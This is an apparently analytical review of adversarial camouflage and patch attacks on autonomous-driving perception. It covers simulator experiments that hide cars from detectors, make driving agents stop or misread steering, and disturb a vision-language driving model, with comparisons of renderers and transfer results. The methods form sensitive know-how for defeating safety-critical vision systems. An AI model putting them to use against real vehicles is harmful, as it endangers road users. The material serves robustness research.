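The experiment doesn't show how well such patches would work on a passing car's camera, because Xu and colleagues did not average over viewpoints or weather. The detector also missed about 300 objects before any attack, so it was not strong. Xu and colleagues leave combining the method with EOT to future work, and suggest replacing the flat transform with a mesh renderer such as PyTorch3D to attack curved objects.

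### Patches against complete driving agents

A detector's score doesn't show whether an attack would make a car brake or leave its lane. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on three camera-based agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for programs that drive a simulated car. They left the agents' code unchanged. The attacker knows the weights of the vision model but not the rest of the agent.

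Rails predicts steering, throttle and braking directly. NEAT predicts waypoints, a short list of positions the car should pass through, and TCP predicts both waypoints and control commands. A controller turns waypoints into steering and throttle by correcting the gap between the planned and actual movement. To stop a car that follows waypoints, the attack minimises

A = Σ ‖(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖²

where (xᵢ, yᵢ) is a waypoint measured from the car. The loss is zero when all the waypoints lie at the car's present position, which tells the controller to stay there. The steering attack instead penalises the distance from a speed and a steering angle that the attacker has chosen.

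Wong and colleagues drove each agent through the target location five times on a straight road and eight times at a turn, recording the camera images. They then calculated the patch's corners from its centre, size and orientation, discarded points behind the camera, and warped the patch with PyTorch's perspective transform. During optimisation, they varied the patch's colours slightly and blurred it to imitate the camera's limited resolution.

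CARLA's daylight bleached the colours of the finished patches. The researchers tried to model this effect but eventually turned off lighting for the patch by setting its material to "Unlit" and making it emit its own colours, so it behaves more like a screen than a printed sheet. This brings the patch closer to the images used in optimisation, but it also removes the lighting problem that made the pasted patches fail in Xu and colleagues' experiment, which a printed patch on a sunny road would still face.

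The stopping attack worked on all three agents at the one location tested. With TCP, the researchers repeated the test three times and the car stopped each time. It drove on with no patch, with a patch of random noise, and with a patch optimised without the adjustments for colour and blur.

| Agent | Stopping attack | Steering attack |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stopped | Model misled, car stayed in its lane |
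| NEAT | Car stopped | Model misled, car stayed in its lane |
| Rails | Car stopped | No result reported |

The steering patches were meant to send the car into the oncoming lane on the straight road and make it miss a right turn. They changed the direction the models predicted, but not the car's path. TCP and NEAT compare the direction of the predicted waypoints with that of the next target point on the GPS route, and steer towards the target point if the two differ too much.

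When Wong and colleagues disabled this rule in TCP, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. The NEAT car still took the right turn without the rule, probably because the controller smoothed out the false prediction. They also bypassed the vision model and fed both agents a constant left turn. With the rules active, neither car left its lane, so even a perfect attack on the model would have failed there. For TCP, they calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30 percent of the locations in that town.

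The rule corrects only the direction of travel, which is probably why it didn't prevent the stops. The tests cover two locations and a handful of runs, too few to estimate how often either attack would succeed elsewhere. The three agents also date from 2021 and 2022, and several later Leaderboard entries combine the camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. A printed pattern would hardly affect LiDAR.

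## How has the gap between the differentiable renderer and the simulator been narrowed?

Researchers have narrowed the gap in four ways. Some use no gradient from a renderer and instead judge each pattern by how a detector responds to it in the simulator. Others train a network to reproduce the simulator's lighting, and others use a renderer with a better physical model of light and materials. The newest approach couples a simulator that draws the scene with a differentiable renderer that updates the texture.

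### Working without a renderer's gradient

*CAMOU* (Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues, 2019) replaces the simulator and the detector with a single neural network. The method alternates between training the network to predict how the detector will score a car carrying a given pattern and searching for the pattern with the lowest predicted score.

According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the network takes inputs including the pattern and the background scene, and estimates the detector's score without drawing an image. The estimate is differentiable with respect to the pattern, so the attacker can compute a gradient even though the simulator doesn't provide one.

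The two tasks alternate because a search for low predicted scores also finds the network's mistakes. Suppose the network predicts a detector score of 0.1 for a striped camouflage pattern unlike anything in its training data. The researchers render a car with that pattern in the simulator, and the detector's actual score is 0.6. They add this result to the training data, and the retrained network predicts a higher score for the stripes.

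The experiments used Unreal Engine and the detectors Mask R-CNN and YOLOv3. In one picture, one of the detectors labelled the camouflaged car as a cake. Zhang and colleagues report that the pattern hid the vehicle in many test cases and also worked in other environments, on other vehicles and against other detectors.

CAMOU's weakness is that each test gives the network only a score to learn from, and no error signals for individual pixels.

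*Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* searches for a repeated mosaic block by testing candidates in CARLA itself rather than predicting the results. The search needs neither the detector's weights nor a differentiable renderer. Suryanto and colleagues describe it as a genetic algorithm, which tests a set of candidates and forms the next set by combining and slightly changing the best ones. With 50 candidates and 24 views of each, one round would take 1,200 renderings. Estimating a gradient for a block's 768 colour values by changing one value at a time would take more than 18,000 renderings with the same 24 views.

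In their 2022 paper on DTA, Suryanto and colleagues recreated both methods in CARLA and tested them on a Toyota Camry at 200 locations in four towns, with the camera 5 to 15 metres away. These scores are average precisions at an IoU threshold of 0.5, in percent, as are the scores in the rest of this section unless otherwise stated.

| Pattern | EfficientDet-D0 | YOLOv4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 99 |
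| Random | 62 | 89 |
| CAMOU | 53 | 81 |
| Genetic search | 46 | 77 |

The unoptimised random pattern caused most of the drop on EfficientDet-D0. CAMOU improved on it by 9 and 8 points, and the genetic search by 16 and 12. The genetic search, which tests patterns directly in the simulator, therefore worked somewhat better than CAMOU, which uses the gradient of a predicted score, although both were baselines for the group's own attack.

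### Learning how the simulator colours a car

DTA keeps the detector's own gradient and replaces only the renderer with a trained network. The network takes a picture of the car in a fixed, flat colour, cut out of a CARLA image, along with the new texture, already projected onto the car's outline. It outputs a picture of the car with the new texture under the same light.

Inside the network, a feature extractor processes only the first picture and produces four colour maps of the same size. A second part adds these maps to the texture, subtracts them or multiplies by them. In whatever order it does so, each colour value of the output has the form

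I = p t + q

apart from any clipping at the end. Here t is the texture's value at that pixel, and p and q come from the maps. In the cloudy scene described earlier, the light multiplied each texel by 0.2 and added 0.3 from the sky, so p should be 0.2 and q should be 0.3. On the windscreen p should be 0, which leaves the glass unpainted.

One picture doesn't determine p and q. If the flat paint value is 0.8 and the pixel value is 0.46, the panel could have p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, or p = 0.575 and no reflection. The network has to use the rest of the picture to tell these cases apart, which it learns from examples of the same view in different colours. Suryanto and colleagues placed the car at 75 points in one CARLA town, photographed it from eight directions at each point, and repeated each view with 50 random colours, which gave 30,000 images. They used flat colours so that errors in placing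 a pattern couldn't affect the training.

DTA's feature extractor never processes the new texture. Suryanto and colleagues chose this design to prevent overfitting, but it also leaves the optimiser much less to exploit, because the errors in p and q stay the same for a given view whatever the pattern. With CAMOU's network, an optimiser can search for patterns with wrongly low predictions.

The ablation compared three types of feature extractor (plain convolutional, residual and densely connected) with two, three or four layers. The residual type did best overall, and the best network had a mean squared error of 0.00068 on new locations and colours, or a typical error of about 7 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the average includes the black area around the cut-out car, the error on the car itself is larger. The ablation measures how well the networks draw flat-coloured cars. It doesn't measure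 how much the better renderer strengthens the attack.

In the CARLA test, DTA's texture lowered EfficientDet-D0's score to 34, compared with 46 for the genetic search. YOLOv4's score was 76 with DTA's texture, one point lower than with the search. Both methods used a repeated block, and DTA's was just 16 by 16 texels, which may have left the gradient little to improve. DTA also placed the block with an inaccurate projection, and used random shifts, rotations and changes of size to try to offset the error. DTA's lead was larger in a transfer test that used another car, an Audi TT, and textures optimised against EfficientDet-D0. Faster R-CNN scored 41 with DTA's texture, 55 with CAMOU's and 56 with the genetic search's.

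### Adding weather to a mesh renderer

DTA's network learns lighting effects but uses only a rough projection to place the pattern. Kato et al.'s neural renderer places a UV texture accurately but uses its own simple lighting. *RAUCA* combines accurate texture placement with learned lighting in a component called Neural Renderer Plus.

The neural renderer takes the mesh, the texture and the camera parameters, and draws the car. A separate network, the environment feature extractor, takes a picture of a white car cut out of the CARLA image and produces two maps, E₁ and E₂. The final picture of the car is

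X = E₁ · X_nr + E₂

where X_nr is the neural renderer's picture and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The attack then adds the CARLA background and runs the detector.

In a simple model, two maps are enough to reproduce fog. Fog lets through part of the light from the car and adds its own grey. Suppose it lets through 40 percent and adds 0.42 to each pixel. Two pixels with values of 0.15 and 0.60 become 0.48 and 0.66, so their difference shrinks from 0.45 to 0.18. Setting E₁ = 0.4 and E₂ = 0.42 makes the renderer reproduce this effect exactly, so the optimiser can look for a pattern that still works at low contrast.

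To train the extractor, the researchers used 69,120 CARLA images of an Audi e-tron in preset colours. The images covered 16 weather conditions, combining four sun heights with four fog densities. The loss compares the rendered car with CARLA's and divides by the share of the image that the car fills, because a distant car would otherwise contribute little to it. This weighting lowered the mean error on the car from 6.76 to 5.23 at a distance of 20, and from 7.22 to 6.50 at a distance of 5.

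RAUCA's main ablation supplies the comparison that DTA's lacks. It changes the renderer and the training weather separately and tests the finished textures in CARLA. These are YOLOv3's scores:

| Training images | Neural renderer alone | With the environment network |
|---|---|---|
| Default weather | 60 | 42 |
| 16 kinds of weather | 64 | 30 |

Adding more weather conditions helped only when the renderer could reproduce their effect on the car. With the neural renderer alone, the background turned foggy or dark while the car stayed bright. The researchers suggest that this stronger contrast pushed the optimisation in the wrong direction.

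A random pattern scored 62.3 in the main comparison, which appears to use the same test. The two textures from the neural renderer alone were therefore hardly better than random colours. *FCA*'s published texture, made with the same renderer, did better at 55.5, so the ablation may understate what the older method can do. Even so, the full version of RAUCA beat *FCA* by 25 points.

The main comparison used both the 16 kinds of weather from the training and 16 new ones:

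| Texture | YOLOv3, training weather | YOLOv3, new weather | Faster R-CNN, training weather | Faster R-CNN, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 70.0 | 81.4 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Random | 62.3 | 75.2 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| *FCA* | 55.5 | 63.4 | 65.4 | 65.5 |
| DTA | 50.7 | 65.1 | 53.4 | 54.5 |
| *ACTIVE* | 43.9 | 59.4 | 49.6 | 51.3 |
| *RAUCA* | 30.4 | 36.9 | 40.6 | 39.5 |

RAUCA had an advantage in the first and third columns, because only its texture had trained on that weather. The ablation suggests that the varied weather produced most of its lead over *ACTIVE* on YOLOv3, since RAUCA's texture scored 42 when trained in default weather, almost the same as *ACTIVE*. Yet that lead grew from 13.5 to 22.5 points in the new weather, so the texture had not only adapted to the 16 training conditions. The researchers note that these included very dark scenes and dense fog, which are harder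 than most real weather.

RAUCA also has its own attack loss. For each predicted box, it multiplies the confidence that there is an object, the score for "car" and the overlap with the true box, then penalises the highest product. The choice of loss made little difference. RAUCA's method scored 33.1 on YOLOv3 with *FCA*'s loss and 34.8 with *ACTIVE*'s.

Other attacks use nearly the same design. *CNCA* (2024) pairs an environment network with PyTorch3D instead of Kato et al.'s renderer, because PyTorch3D passes gradients through to the UV map. The extended RAUCA paper, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, also switches to an "end-to-end" version of its renderer.

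### Modelling light and materials

A scale and an offset can't describe every effect of light. When light bounces from one painted panel onto another, the result depends on both paints. Suppose panel A receives light of strength 0.5 from the sky and more from panel B, so that its pixel is

I = t_A (0.5 + 0.2 t_B)

When t_A is 0.8, the pixel is 0.42 if panel B is nearly black (0.1) and 0.54 if it is nearly white (0.9). DTA's and RAUCA's networks would produce the same pixel in both cases, because the maps don't depend on the new texture. A physically based renderer, which calculates how light travels between surfaces, can reproduce this difference. The effect is probably small on a car's body, because most panels face away from each other.

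Li and colleagues take this physical approach in FPA, which generates a car's texture with a neural network. Their renderer simulates lights and surface materials. Simulating materials matters because a glossy panel reflects different parts of the sky as the camera moves, while a matt panel looks much the same from all sides.

*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* presents PAV-Camou, a method that uses one differentiable renderer and one physically based renderer. The two renderers' images must match closely, a problem that also arises in UNDREAM.

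R-PGA, by Lou and colleagues, rebuilds the car from relightable Gaussians. Unlike the Gaussians in ordinary Gaussian splatting, these separate the surface's properties from the light falling on it.

Photographs don't always show how much of a surface's brightness comes from its paint and how much from the light. A door with a brightness of 0.60 could have paint of 0.8 in light of 0.75, or paint of 0.6 in light of 1. If the attacker repaints it with paint of 0.2, the new brightness is 0.15 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. Photographs under several known lights would help distinguish the cases. R-PGA also concentrates its training on the conditions in which the attack is weakest, for the same reason as the min-max methods for viewpoints.

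Attacks on clothing have begun to use similar rendering. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds a human figure from Gaussians, keeps its shape fixed, and optimises a clothing texture made of small matching tiles. It relights the figure with panoramic recordings of real light and pastes it into street photographs that an image generator has changed to show sun, rain, dusk or night. The average attack success rate across several detectors was 86.2 percent. As described, the method chooses the figure's lighting and the background separately, so a person in noon sunlight might stand in a dark street. That would reintroduce the mismatch that RAUCA's environment network removes.

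### Coupling Unreal Engine to Mitsuba

In *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) connect Unreal Engine 5 to Mitsuba in a system called UNDREAM, which uses the simulator during optimisation instead of imitating it. They chose Mitsuba because it traces rays of light, which makes its images more realistic than PyTorch3D's, and because Python programs can control it.

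The user first sets up an animated scene in Unreal, with moving cameras and objects. For each frame, UNDREAM extracts the positions of the camera and the adversarial object and writes a matching Mitsuba scene. It also renders the object in plain white, so that the user can check the match. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Unreal renders the frames with the current texture on the object.
2. The detector processes the images, and the program computes the loss and its gradient.
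3. The program passes the gradient to Mitsuba.
4. Mitsuba's scene links the pixels to the texels, and the optimiser updates the texture.
5. The program puts the new texture on the object in Unreal.

Matching the two scenes requires converting between coordinate systems. Unreal uses left-handed axes with z pointing up, while Mitsuba uses right-handed axes with y pointing up. Swapping y and z corrects both differences, because swapping two axes also reverses handedness. A camera at (3, 4, 1.5) in Unreal therefore moves to (3, 1.5, 4) in Mitsuba, before any change of units. Rotations are harder to convert. When a camera looks straight down, as a drone could when viewing a car, two of the three angles that describe its orientation turn it about the same axis, and the conversion can fail.

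(Phute and colleagues give Unreal's unit as the metre and Mitsuba's as the centimetre. Unreal's default unit is in fact the centimetre, so the two labels may have changed places.)

### Which image does the loss use?

The published algorithm computes the loss on Unreal's images and uses Mitsuba only to carry the gradient back, but it writes the gradient as ∇L without specifying what it is taken with respect to. In the successor system, ALLUDE, Phute and colleagues run Unreal in one process and compute the gradients and texture updates in another. Their paper does not make clear whether the second process runs the detector on Unreal's images or on images it renders itself in Mitsuba.

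The two designs introduce different errors into the gradient. Let A_U and A_M be the matrices that turn a texture into pixels in Unreal and in Mitsuba, and δ_U and δ_M the detector's error signals for the two images. If we treat Unreal's image as linear in the texture, the attacker wants the gradient A_Uᵀ δ_U. A loss on Unreal's image gives A_Mᵀ δ_U, which has the right error signals but maps them back to the texels inexactly. A loss on Mitsuba's image gives A_Mᵀ δ_M, which is the exact gradient for Mitsuba's image rather than for Unreal's.

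To illustrate the difference with a single texel, suppose Unreal renders a texel of value t as a pixel of value 0.2t + 0.3 because the sky is cloudy, while Mitsuba's brighter light gives 0.9t. Suppose also that the detector performs worst when the pixel value I is 0.45, so the loss is (I − 0.45)².

If the loss uses Mitsuba's image, the optimisation stops at t = 0.5, where Mitsuba's pixel is 0.45. In Unreal the pixel is then 0.40, and more steps won't correct it.

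If the loss uses Unreal's image, the error signal at t = 0.5 is 2 × (0.40 − 0.45) = −0.10. Mitsuba multiplies this by 0.9 and returns a gradient of −0.09, although the true value is −0.02. The gradient is too large but has the right sign, so the texel keeps getting brighter until it reaches 0.75, where Unreal's pixel matches the target of 0.45. The straight-through estimator for flat patches also reached the right colour with an approximate gradient.

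One of UNDREAM's two optimisers, projected gradient descent (PGD), can reduce the effect of such errors in the gradient's size because it normally uses only the gradient's sign and moves each texel by a fixed step. The sign can still be wrong where the lighting is uneven, as with the flat patches, and the two cameras still have to match.

If the loss were computed on Mitsuba's image, rain or fog in Unreal would affect the optimisation only if the Mitsuba scene also contained it. The automatic conversion covers camera and object poses, and the paper lists no step for copying Unreal's lights, weather or materials. The detector's input would also lack the street unless the user copied it into Mitsuba. The published algorithm is therefore the better design, but the text doesn't prove that the software follows it.

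A mismatch can also come from how the programs save images. Ordinary image files store brightness on a curved scale called sRGB, where 20 percent of full brightness becomes a value of 0.48. Phute and colleagues found that Unreal applies this curve automatically on Windows, but saves the raw value of 0.2 on Linux servers without a screen. A detector trained on ordinary photographs would then receive a very dark image, so ALLUDE forces the conversion on Linux.

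### UNDREAM's results

Phute and colleagues tested UNDREAM on DETR, a transformer-based detector, using PGD and Auto-PGD, which sets its step sizes automatically. The attack budget limits how far each colour value may change, apparently on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 255 allows any texture. Before the attack, classification accuracy and mAP were both 100 percent.

| Budget | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, Auto-PGD | mAP, PGD | mAP, Auto-PGD |
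|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 45.3 | 40.2 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 28.3 | 45.0 | 32.8 |
| 200 | 23.8 | 20.0 | 29.5 | 19.8 |
| 255 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 14.3 | 15.8 |

According to the paper's text, accuracy fell to 9.5 percent and mAP to 6.9 percent. The accuracy figure matches the table, but the mAP figure doesn't appear there, and the lowest mAP listed is 14.3. The attack is strong with either mAP value.

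These results show that the loop can find a damaging texture, but without a comparison to a texture optimised in Mitsuba alone and then moved to Unreal, they don't show that coupling the programs improves an attack. The table also has no result for a random texture, so part of the drop may come from the unusual colouring. The scenes were easy for the detector, which had a baseline of 100 percent.

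### Realism, cost and access

The four approaches differ mainly in when they need the simulator and in which image their gradient belongs to.

| Approach | Image used to judge the texture | Gradient for the texture | When the attacker needs the simulator | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score prediction or search | The simulator's | Of a predicted score, or none | For every new pattern | Many renderings for few colour values |
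| Learned renderer | A network's copy of the simulator's lighting | Exact for the copy | To collect training images | Training the network for each car |
| Physical model | As realistic as its lights and materials | Exact or approximate, depending on the renderer | Not necessarily | Modelling the scene, slow rendering |
| Coupled programs | The simulator's, if the loss uses it | Approximate | At every step | Two renderings per step, matched scenes |

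For one texture, it isn't clear that a learned renderer takes less computation than coupling. RAUCA used about 169,000 CARLA images to train and test its renderer and to optimise the texture. The optimisation went through 40,960 of them five times, or about 205,000 views. A coupled system that used as many views would need a new Unreal rendering for each.

RAUCA's images and trained renderer can be reused for any number of textures on the same car, while a coupled system has to render everything again for each texture, so ten textures would take about two million renderings. But a coupled system can switch to a new object without training a network, as UNDREAM did with a sphere, a bin, a car and an umbrella.

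The methods also need different kinds of access to the simulator. The genetic search needs only a way to put a pattern on the car and read the detector's output. A learned renderer needs pictures of the same car in the same place in many flat colours, which CARLA could produce only after Suryanto and colleagues changed its code. UNDREAM needs the object's mesh and UV map as well as control of the engine.

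CARLA has been awkward to couple with a differentiable renderer because its towns and cars depend on an old version of Unreal. For ALLUDE, Phute and colleagues separated the towns and cars from CARLA and moved them to Unreal Engine 5.7. Researchers can now optimise a texture on a CARLA car in a CARLA street without running CARLA, but the two versions of Unreal light scenes differently, so scores from them are not directly comparable.

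## Do these textures hold up under new viewpoints, new models, defences and in the physical world?

A texture that hides an object from one fixed camera often loses much of its effect when the camera moves. Phute and colleagues measured this in July 2026 with ALLUDE, their system that couples Unreal Engine to Mitsuba. They optimised new textures for ten kinds of object in one study and retested published car textures in another.

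### Ten objects in a hundred settings

ALLUDE offers 10 objects, 5 camera paths, 9 kinds of weather, 4 optimisers and 3 detectors, which makes 5,400 combinations. Phute and colleagues drew 100 of them by Latin hypercube sampling, which makes each option within a factor appear about equally often. They optimised a texture for each combination and tested it under the same conditions. In 14 combinations the detector missed the object even without an attack, which left 86 to score. They counted an attack as successful if mAP@50 fell below 0.5.

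The attack succeeded in 40 of the 86 settings, or 47 percent. The object made the largest difference:

| Object | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Traffic light | 8 of 8 |
| Bus | 8 of 10 |
| Bicycle | 5 of 8 |
| Motorcycle | 5 of 8 |
| Bench | 2 of 4 |
| Car | 4 of 8 |
| Parking meter | 4 of 10 |
| Stop sign | 3 of 10 |
| Pedestrian | 1 of 10 |
| Fire hydrant | 0 of 10 |

Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise pedestrians and hydrants mainly by their outline, which a texture can't change. However, they also list stop signs among the objects that should be easy to attack through texture, and most attacks on the stop sign failed. Other differences between the objects may also have affected the results. Each object stood in only one scene, so the bus and the hydrant had different streets behind them. The optimiser could change only the clothes on the pedestrian and only the face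 of the stop sign, and Unreal applied the textures differently to different objects.

The camera path was the only other significant factor. Attacks succeeded in 78 percent of settings with a fixed, raised camera, 65 percent with a close orbit, 45 percent with a wide orbit, 41 percent with a fixed camera in front, and 20 percent with a flyover. Phute and colleagues conclude that success falls as the path becomes more complex. The flyover result fits this, but attacks succeeded less often with the fixed camera in front than with either orbit, so the viewing angle may matter as much as the movement.

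Weather, optimiser and detector had no significant effect, but the sample was too small to rule out moderate effects. The success rate was 56 percent against Faster R-CNN, the oldest of the three detectors, and 38 percent against YOLOv11, the newest. Phute and colleagues draw no conclusion from this difference.

They explain the weather result by saying that each texture was optimised and tested in the same conditions. This explanation may be wrong. According to the paper's supplement, the detector processes images rendered by Mitsuba during optimisation, so those images may not have included the rain and fog in the Unreal scene.

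The 47 percent figure could be too low an estimate of what such attacks can do, because the optimisations used at most 800 frames (80 updates of 10 frames each), while *FCA*'s used 62,500 views. It could also be too high, because the study has no random-noise control and some of the successes may come from unusual colours alone.

### Published textures compared with random noise

The second study does have this control. Phute and colleagues put six textures on an Audi e-tron and ran the detector DETR on the images. They tested nine kinds of weather from the fixed, raised camera, and then four other camera paths at clear noon. These are the mAP@50 scores, with simple averages for the weather tests and for the four paths:

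| Texture | Nine weathers, average | Fixed, front | Flyover | Close orbit | Wide orbit | Four paths, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Random noise | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| CAMOU | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| *FCA* | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| *RAUCA* | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
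| ALLUDE's own | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

*RAUCA* scored 0.00 in all nine kinds of weather. *FCA* scored 0.12 or less in seven of them, but 1.00 at clear noon and 0.98 in light rain, where it had practically no effect. Its texture seems to work best in bad weather or poor light.

Random noise gave similar results, however. It scored 1.00 at noon, 0.10 at dusk, 0.00 at night and in heavy fog, and 0.03 in heavy rain. DETR therefore misses a car covered in unoptimised noise in many of these conditions. *FCA*'s texture clearly improves on noise in light and medium fog, where it scored 0.06 and 0.00 and noise scored 1.00 in both. *RAUCA* also beat noise there, as well as at noon and in light rain. CAMOU did worse than noise on average.

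On the three paths with a moving camera, random noise averaged 0.76. *FCA*, CAMOU and ALLUDE's own texture averaged between 0.81 and 0.83, slightly weaker than noise. Only *RAUCA*, at 0.54, was stronger. *FCA* beats noise in the last column only because of its result with the fixed camera in front of the car.

The nine weather scores are also weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be, because they all come from the same camera position, with 48 frames per test. The car looks nearly the same in each frame, so the detector tends to find it in almost all of them or almost none. *RAUCA*'s zeros show that it works from that position in nine kinds of weather. ALLUDE's own texture had a further advantage because Phute and colleagues optimised it against DETR from the same position.

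The published textures had no such advantage, because *FCA* and *RAUCA* were made with YOLOv3 and CAMOU with Mask R-CNN, so their scores on DETR are transfer results. Phute and colleagues also had to replace the car's UV map, which differed from the one the textures were made for. A test rendering matched a reference picture, but the comparison does not include a run against YOLOv3, which would have shown whether the converted *FCA* and *RAUCA* textures still worked on their original target. The study covers only one car.

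Tests from separate fixed viewpoints can't show how detection changes along a camera path. Phute and colleagues raise this objection to PADetBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests physical attacks on object detectors from sampled static viewpoints.

*FCA* had reported much more favourable results from its own viewpoint test. It rendered 4,320 views of the car against a blank background, at six distances and six heights, and ran YOLOv5 on them. The attack success rate was at least 68.6 percent for every combination of distance and direction, and 100 percent for most directions at distances of 1.5, 3 and 20.

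The perfect rates at distance 20 may be based on few images, because this measure only includes cars that the detector found before the attack. At distance 15, one group of 90 images has a rate of 80.85 percent. The only fraction with a denominator of 90 or less that gives this rate is 38/47, so YOLOv5 apparently missed the unpainted car in 43 of the 90 images.

The same researchers also hid parts of the car. At a distance of 5, the success rate was 62 percent with up to 30 percent of the body hidden and 73 percent with at least 70 percent hidden. A mostly hidden car is probably so hard to detect that a small disturbance is enough, which would explain why the rate was higher even though less of the pattern was visible.

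### One texture against several detectors

An attacker who doesn't know which detector a camera uses can optimise the texture against several at once. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet, using a method they call JMOF.

They chose the four from a larger pool by comparing the detectors' gradients with respect to the texture. For detectors a and b, the similarity is

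S = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

The similarity between two detectors is 1 if the same change to the texture works best against both, and −1 if the change that misleads one detector helps the other. Liu and colleagues started with the least similar pair, then kept adding the detector least similar to those already chosen. A texture optimised against two similar detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred poorly. Going from two to four detectors improved transfer, but adding a fifth helped little.

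JMOF then has to combine the gradients from the different detectors into one update. If a texture had only two texels and two detectors gave gradients of (10, 0) and (0, 1), the average would be (5, 0.5), and the second detector would have little influence. JMOF therefore divides the texture into blocks of 16 × 16 texels and transforms the gradients in each block so that they have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. In the example, the gradients become roughly (7.1, 0) and (0, 7.1), and their average is (3.6, 3.6). JMOF then gives more weight to detectors that still detect the car.

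As Liu and colleagues define it, this transformation doesn't shorten the step when detectors disagree strongly, although they write that it does and that this should make the optimisation more careful. For two gradients of length 1 with equal weights, the combined step has a length of 0.71 whatever the angle between them, unless they point in exactly the same or opposite directions. The plain average does shrink, from a length of 1 when the gradients point the same way to 0 when they are opposite.

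The loss has two parts. One penalises the confidence of every box that overlaps the car, whatever its label. The other weakens and evens out the detector's internal responses in the area of the car. Removing the second part lowered the success rate on convolutional detectors not used in training from 82.1 to 68.8 percent.

The test images came from 20 new locations in CARLA, at distances of 5 to 40 metres and elevations of 0 to 50 degrees. The full method succeeded in 76.8 percent of cases on the four training detectors, 82.1 percent on other convolutional detectors and 80.0 percent on other transformer-based ones. Textures usually work less well on models they weren't optimised against. The opposite result here probably means that the four training detectors included some of the detectors that were hardest to fool.

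The attacker also had some information about the other detectors. They were in the pool whose gradients Liu and colleagues compared when choosing the four, and an attacker can't compute the gradients of an unknown detector. The definition of success is also lenient, because it includes every image in which the detector's confidence in the painted car is below 50 percent. At 40 metres, the plain car may sometimes score below that threshold too.

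The results by angle agree with those for Liang and colleagues' texture, which was weakest at ground level. All the methods worked well on the front, rear and roof of the car, but most lost much of their effect when the camera was level with the car and at its side, where Liu and colleagues say more unpainted surface is visible. JMOF's success rate fell least. Liu and colleagues credit this partly to hiding random blocks of the texture during optimisation, so that the attack can't depend on a few spots. Leaving out this step lowered the success rate by about six percentage points.

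The older methods still had some effect on the detector they were optimised against and on similar ones, but did much worse on others. Examples are *FCA*, optimised against YOLOv3, and a method optimised against Swin-T. The new method also did poorly on ConvNeXt and RTMDet when it was trained against only one detector.

Each method in these comparisons appears to have used its own renderer, so a weak result could be due to the renderer. Liu and colleagues therefore re-optimised several of the older attacks with their own renderer, which models reflections from the car's surface. The older attacks improved, but none performed as well as JMOF. Better rendering explains part of the original gap, and the loss and the choice of training detectors probably explain much of the rest. The comparison would be more convincing if the developers of the older attacks had tuned them for the new renderer.

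When textures were trained against a single detector, those trained on Swin-T transferred better to convolutional detectors than those trained on YOLOv3, even though Swin-T is a transformer and YOLOv3 is convolutional. Swin-T's gradients were more similar to those of the convolutional detectors in the pool than YOLOv3's were, so similar gradients may predict transfer better than similar architectures do.

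A texture optimised only against detectors can also affect segmentation models. Liu and colleagues measured how well these models outlined the car, and found that such a texture lowered MaskFormer's intersection over union from 85.1 to 54.7 percent, but SAN's only from 84.4 to 80.4. When they replaced one of the two training detectors with the segmentation model KNet, MaskFormer's score fell to 27.1 and SAN's to 63.2. The new texture reduced detection less. Cascade R-CNN's average precision was 89.8 for the plain car, 21.8 with the detector-only texture and 28.8 with the new one.

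### A driving model that answers in words

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attacks one called Dolphins, which describes traffic scenes and recommends what the car should do. Because Dolphins answers in free-form text, an attack has no obvious number to minimise, as it would with a detector's "car" score.

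Kong and colleagues therefore attack the model's internal features. For each view, they minimise the cosine similarity between the features of the plain car and those of the painted one, both in the image encoder and in the projector, the layer that turns image features into input for the language model. The loss doesn't involve the user's question, so the same texture can disturb answers to many questions.

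They trained the texture with a neural renderer on 6,000 CARLA images at distances of 5 and 10 metres. Views from 22.5 degrees above the horizontal appeared three times as often as those from 45 or 67.5 degrees, because the attack had often failed at 22.5 degrees. The first three columns below give the success rates in percent for questions about planning, prediction and perception. Text similarity, from 0 to 1, compares the wording of the answer with that of the answer for the plain car, and the last column is a language model's rating out of 10. Lower values in the last two columns mean a stronger attack.

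| Texture | Planning | Prediction | Perception | Text similarity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 8.2 |
| DAS | 36 | 16 | 5 | 0.55 | 7.9 |
| *FCA* | 26 | 24 | 4 | 0.57 | 8.4 |
| *RAUCA* | 14 | 40 | 18 | 0.48 | 7.1 |
| Kong and colleagues | 78 | 56 | 28 | 0.41 | 4.3 |

The random texture greatly changed the wording of the answers but never counted as a successful attack, so text similarity alone is a poor measure of harm. The answers for *FCA*'s texture were rated slightly better than those for the random texture, so by this rating its optimised pattern did no more damage than random colours. A texture made to fool detectors transfers only partly to this kind of model.

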